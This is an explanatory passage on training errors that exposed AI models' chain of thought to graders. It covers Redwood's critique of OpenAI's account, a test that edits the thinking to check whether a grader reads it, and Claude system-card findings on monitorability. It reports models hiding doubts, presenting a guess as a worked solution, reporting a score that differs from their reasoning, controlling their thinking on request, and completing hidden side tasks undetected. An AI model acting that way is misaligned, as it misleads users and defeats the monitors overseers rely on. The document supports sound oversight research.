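then training on N trajectories should change the thinking about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which the thinking determined the entire reward. This follows from a simple policy gradient with small updates, though real training algorithms may behave differently. Redwood therefore asked for a related statistic that OpenAI had not published: the average difference between the rewards from judges with and without access, divided by the standard deviation of the reward over the course of training.

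Because the monitorability score is an average, it could also fail to show that a model had stopped making rare admissions. In Redwood's example, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and receives a lower reward only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all trajectories, though Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. OpenAI told Redwood that it considered this scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons.

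OpenAI also described experiments testing whether various amounts of this kind of training changed the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. One was how confident the thinking sounded, which is encouraging for doubts like the one in the login example. Redwood finds the experiments compelling for the properties they covered. But training may change some properties faster than others, and rare admissions of bad goals could be more sensitive to it than general tone is.

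Redwood's reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news had caused. The reviewer put the chance that the training had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even then, a model's thinking would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was taking it. The suppression would mainly hinder researchers who study transcripts to find out whether a model has bad goals, and it could spread to later models that learn from these models' outputs.

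These judgements depend on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the account looks very reasonable if you give the company the benefit of the doubt wherever it leaves something out. It would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only favourable results, because several of its assurances rely on evidence it did not share.

### Testing whether a grader responds to thinking

Redwood's criticism of Anthropic includes a test that could find exposed thinking automatically. A developer takes a stored trajectory, changes only the thinking, runs the grader again and checks whether the score moves. In the earlier notation, let τ′ be a copy of the trajectory τ in which new text replaces one or more of the thinking blocks r_t, while every action a_t and tool result o_t stays the same. If the grader view V leaves out the thinking, then

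V(τ′) = V(τ), and so g(V(τ′)) = g(V(τ)).

For a grader without randomness, any difference between the two scores proves that the thinking reached it in some form.

In the login example, the developer could replace the 200 tokens of doubt at step 3 with 200 tokens of confidence in the diagnosis. A test suite would give the same score. A judge that rejects contradictions between the thinking and the final message would have rejected the original but might accept the edited version.

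The developer has to grade the stored actions rather than let the agent continue from the edited thought. If earlier thinking stays in context, the agent might act differently at step 4, and that alone could change the score. The replacement should also be the same length as the original, because otherwise a length penalty like DeepSeek's would change the score even though no grader had read the content. If the harness sends the judge a summary of the thinking, the software has to write a new summary after the edit, or the test will miss any effect the thinking has on the score through the summary.

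Language model judges give somewhat different scores each time, so the developer has to compare averages. Suppose a judge's scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. If an edit shifts the average score by one point, it would take about 8 runs of each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. A shift of a tenth of a point would take about 800. The developer can spread these runs over many trajectories, which also shows whether the effect is general. Unlike OpenAI's comparison of judges, this one keeps the judge's prompt identical, so differences between prompts add no noise.

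If editing the thinking doesn't change the score, the grader may still have received the thinking. A grader might ignore an expression of doubt but react to a mention of cheating, so the test needs several kinds of edit. A developer can check for access more directly by planting a distinctive phrase in the thinking and searching the grader's input for it. The edits are still needed to test whether the grader used the thinking.

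The same method can test a filter for supervised data by changing the thinking in an example and checking whether the filter still accepts it. The method can't reveal spillover, because a grader that reads only the output gives both versions the same score. Outside users of Claude or GPT models can't run the test on the companies' training, because it requires the full thinking and the original graders. An auditor with access to both could run it and publish the result without revealing the thinking or how the graders work.

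### Later Claude models

Two months after disclosing the error in Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported further exposure of the chain of thought in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic attributes this accidental supervision to technical errors that affected "a small fraction of episodes". Like the April account, the card gives no separate figure for thinking between tool calls.

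Anthropic discussed the subject again in an August risk report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a section of it under a heading about exposing reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot". According to a news summary from Webull, a brokerage, the exposure affected 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary also reports that Anthropic considers this figure a lower bound and that new controls aim to reduce it below 0.1%. Small random samples would rarely reveal exposure at that level, so Anthropic would need automated checks to know whether it had met the target.

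Because of the errors, Anthropic tested how easily a monitor could follow Mythos 5's reasoning. When solving mathematics and physics problems, the model mentioned known solution methods in its thinking about as often as other Claude models did. But it was good at controlling its thinking on request. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran some of OpenAI's tests of this ability with a specially tuned prompt. Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. All three rates are higher than any OpenAI had found, though OpenAI used a different prompt and different models. Anthropic found that the tuned prompt made a larger difference for Mythos 5 than for any other model it tested, so a low score under a standard prompt may understate how well a model can control its thinking.

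The institute found Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected, but Anthropic found it worse in both of its own tests. Anthropic thinks the results probably differ because the tasks and monitors were different. It concluded that Mythos 5 is likely harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview or slightly easier.

Mythos Preview had more exposed episodes than the reported minimum for Mythos 5, and it also had more control over its thinking. This is consistent with exposure increasing control, but comparing two models can't establish a cause. Their training also differed in many other ways, and the ability to follow instructions about thinking may simply come with greater general ability.

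In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 updated the evidence on alignment risk, and that update reported no new exposure of reasoning to graders. Anthropic's automated audit found less "unfaithful thinking" than in Opus 4.8, but more thinking that was hard to read. The first result depends on Anthropic's unusual definition, which counts thinking as unfaithful if it would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the model's visible output. The agent in the login example would count as unfaithful, and it could improve its score either by telling the user about its doubt or by no longer writing the doubt down.

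Opus 5's training transcripts contain real cases like the login example. Given a visual puzzle about folding a cube, the model wrote in its thinking that it would guess option B, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had worked this out. In another case, it repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its thinking but reported 0.82 without explanation. Anthropic found these mismatches by having models summarise about 1.5 million training episodes, then reviewing the summaries and some of the transcripts. Opus 5's thinking therefore still revealed at least some things that its answers concealed. The review couldn't count cases where the model guessed without mentioning it in its thinking.

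By September, Anthropic had a model with even more control over its thinking. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling their thinking and completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Separating exposure from its effects

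A company can check its records to see whether graders received a model's reasoning, but to determine the effect, it would need to know how the model would have turned out otherwise. For example, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, but the score alone doesn't show whether the cause was graders, spillover, older models' transcripts or greater ability.

The most direct approach is to repeat the training without the error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, but this is expensive for the largest models. A cheaper approach would be to compare different kinds of task, since Anthropic's error affected only some of them. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Mythos Preview's control over its thinking differed between software engineering, which was unaffected, and the three affected areas. Differences between the tasks would produce some difference anyway, so the comparison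 also needs a model trained without the error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reads the thinking and catches the following shares of planted misbehaviour.

| Model | Affected kinds of task | Other tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained with the error | 80% | 90% | −10 |
| Trained without the error | 88% | 92% | −4 |

The affected kinds of task are 4 points harder to monitor even for the second model. The remaining 6 points would be an estimate of the exposure's effect. That estimate would probably be too low, because a model that learned to leave things out in office tasks could also do so when coding, which would lower the 90% as well. If the habit spread evenly to every kind of task, there would be no difference left to measure.
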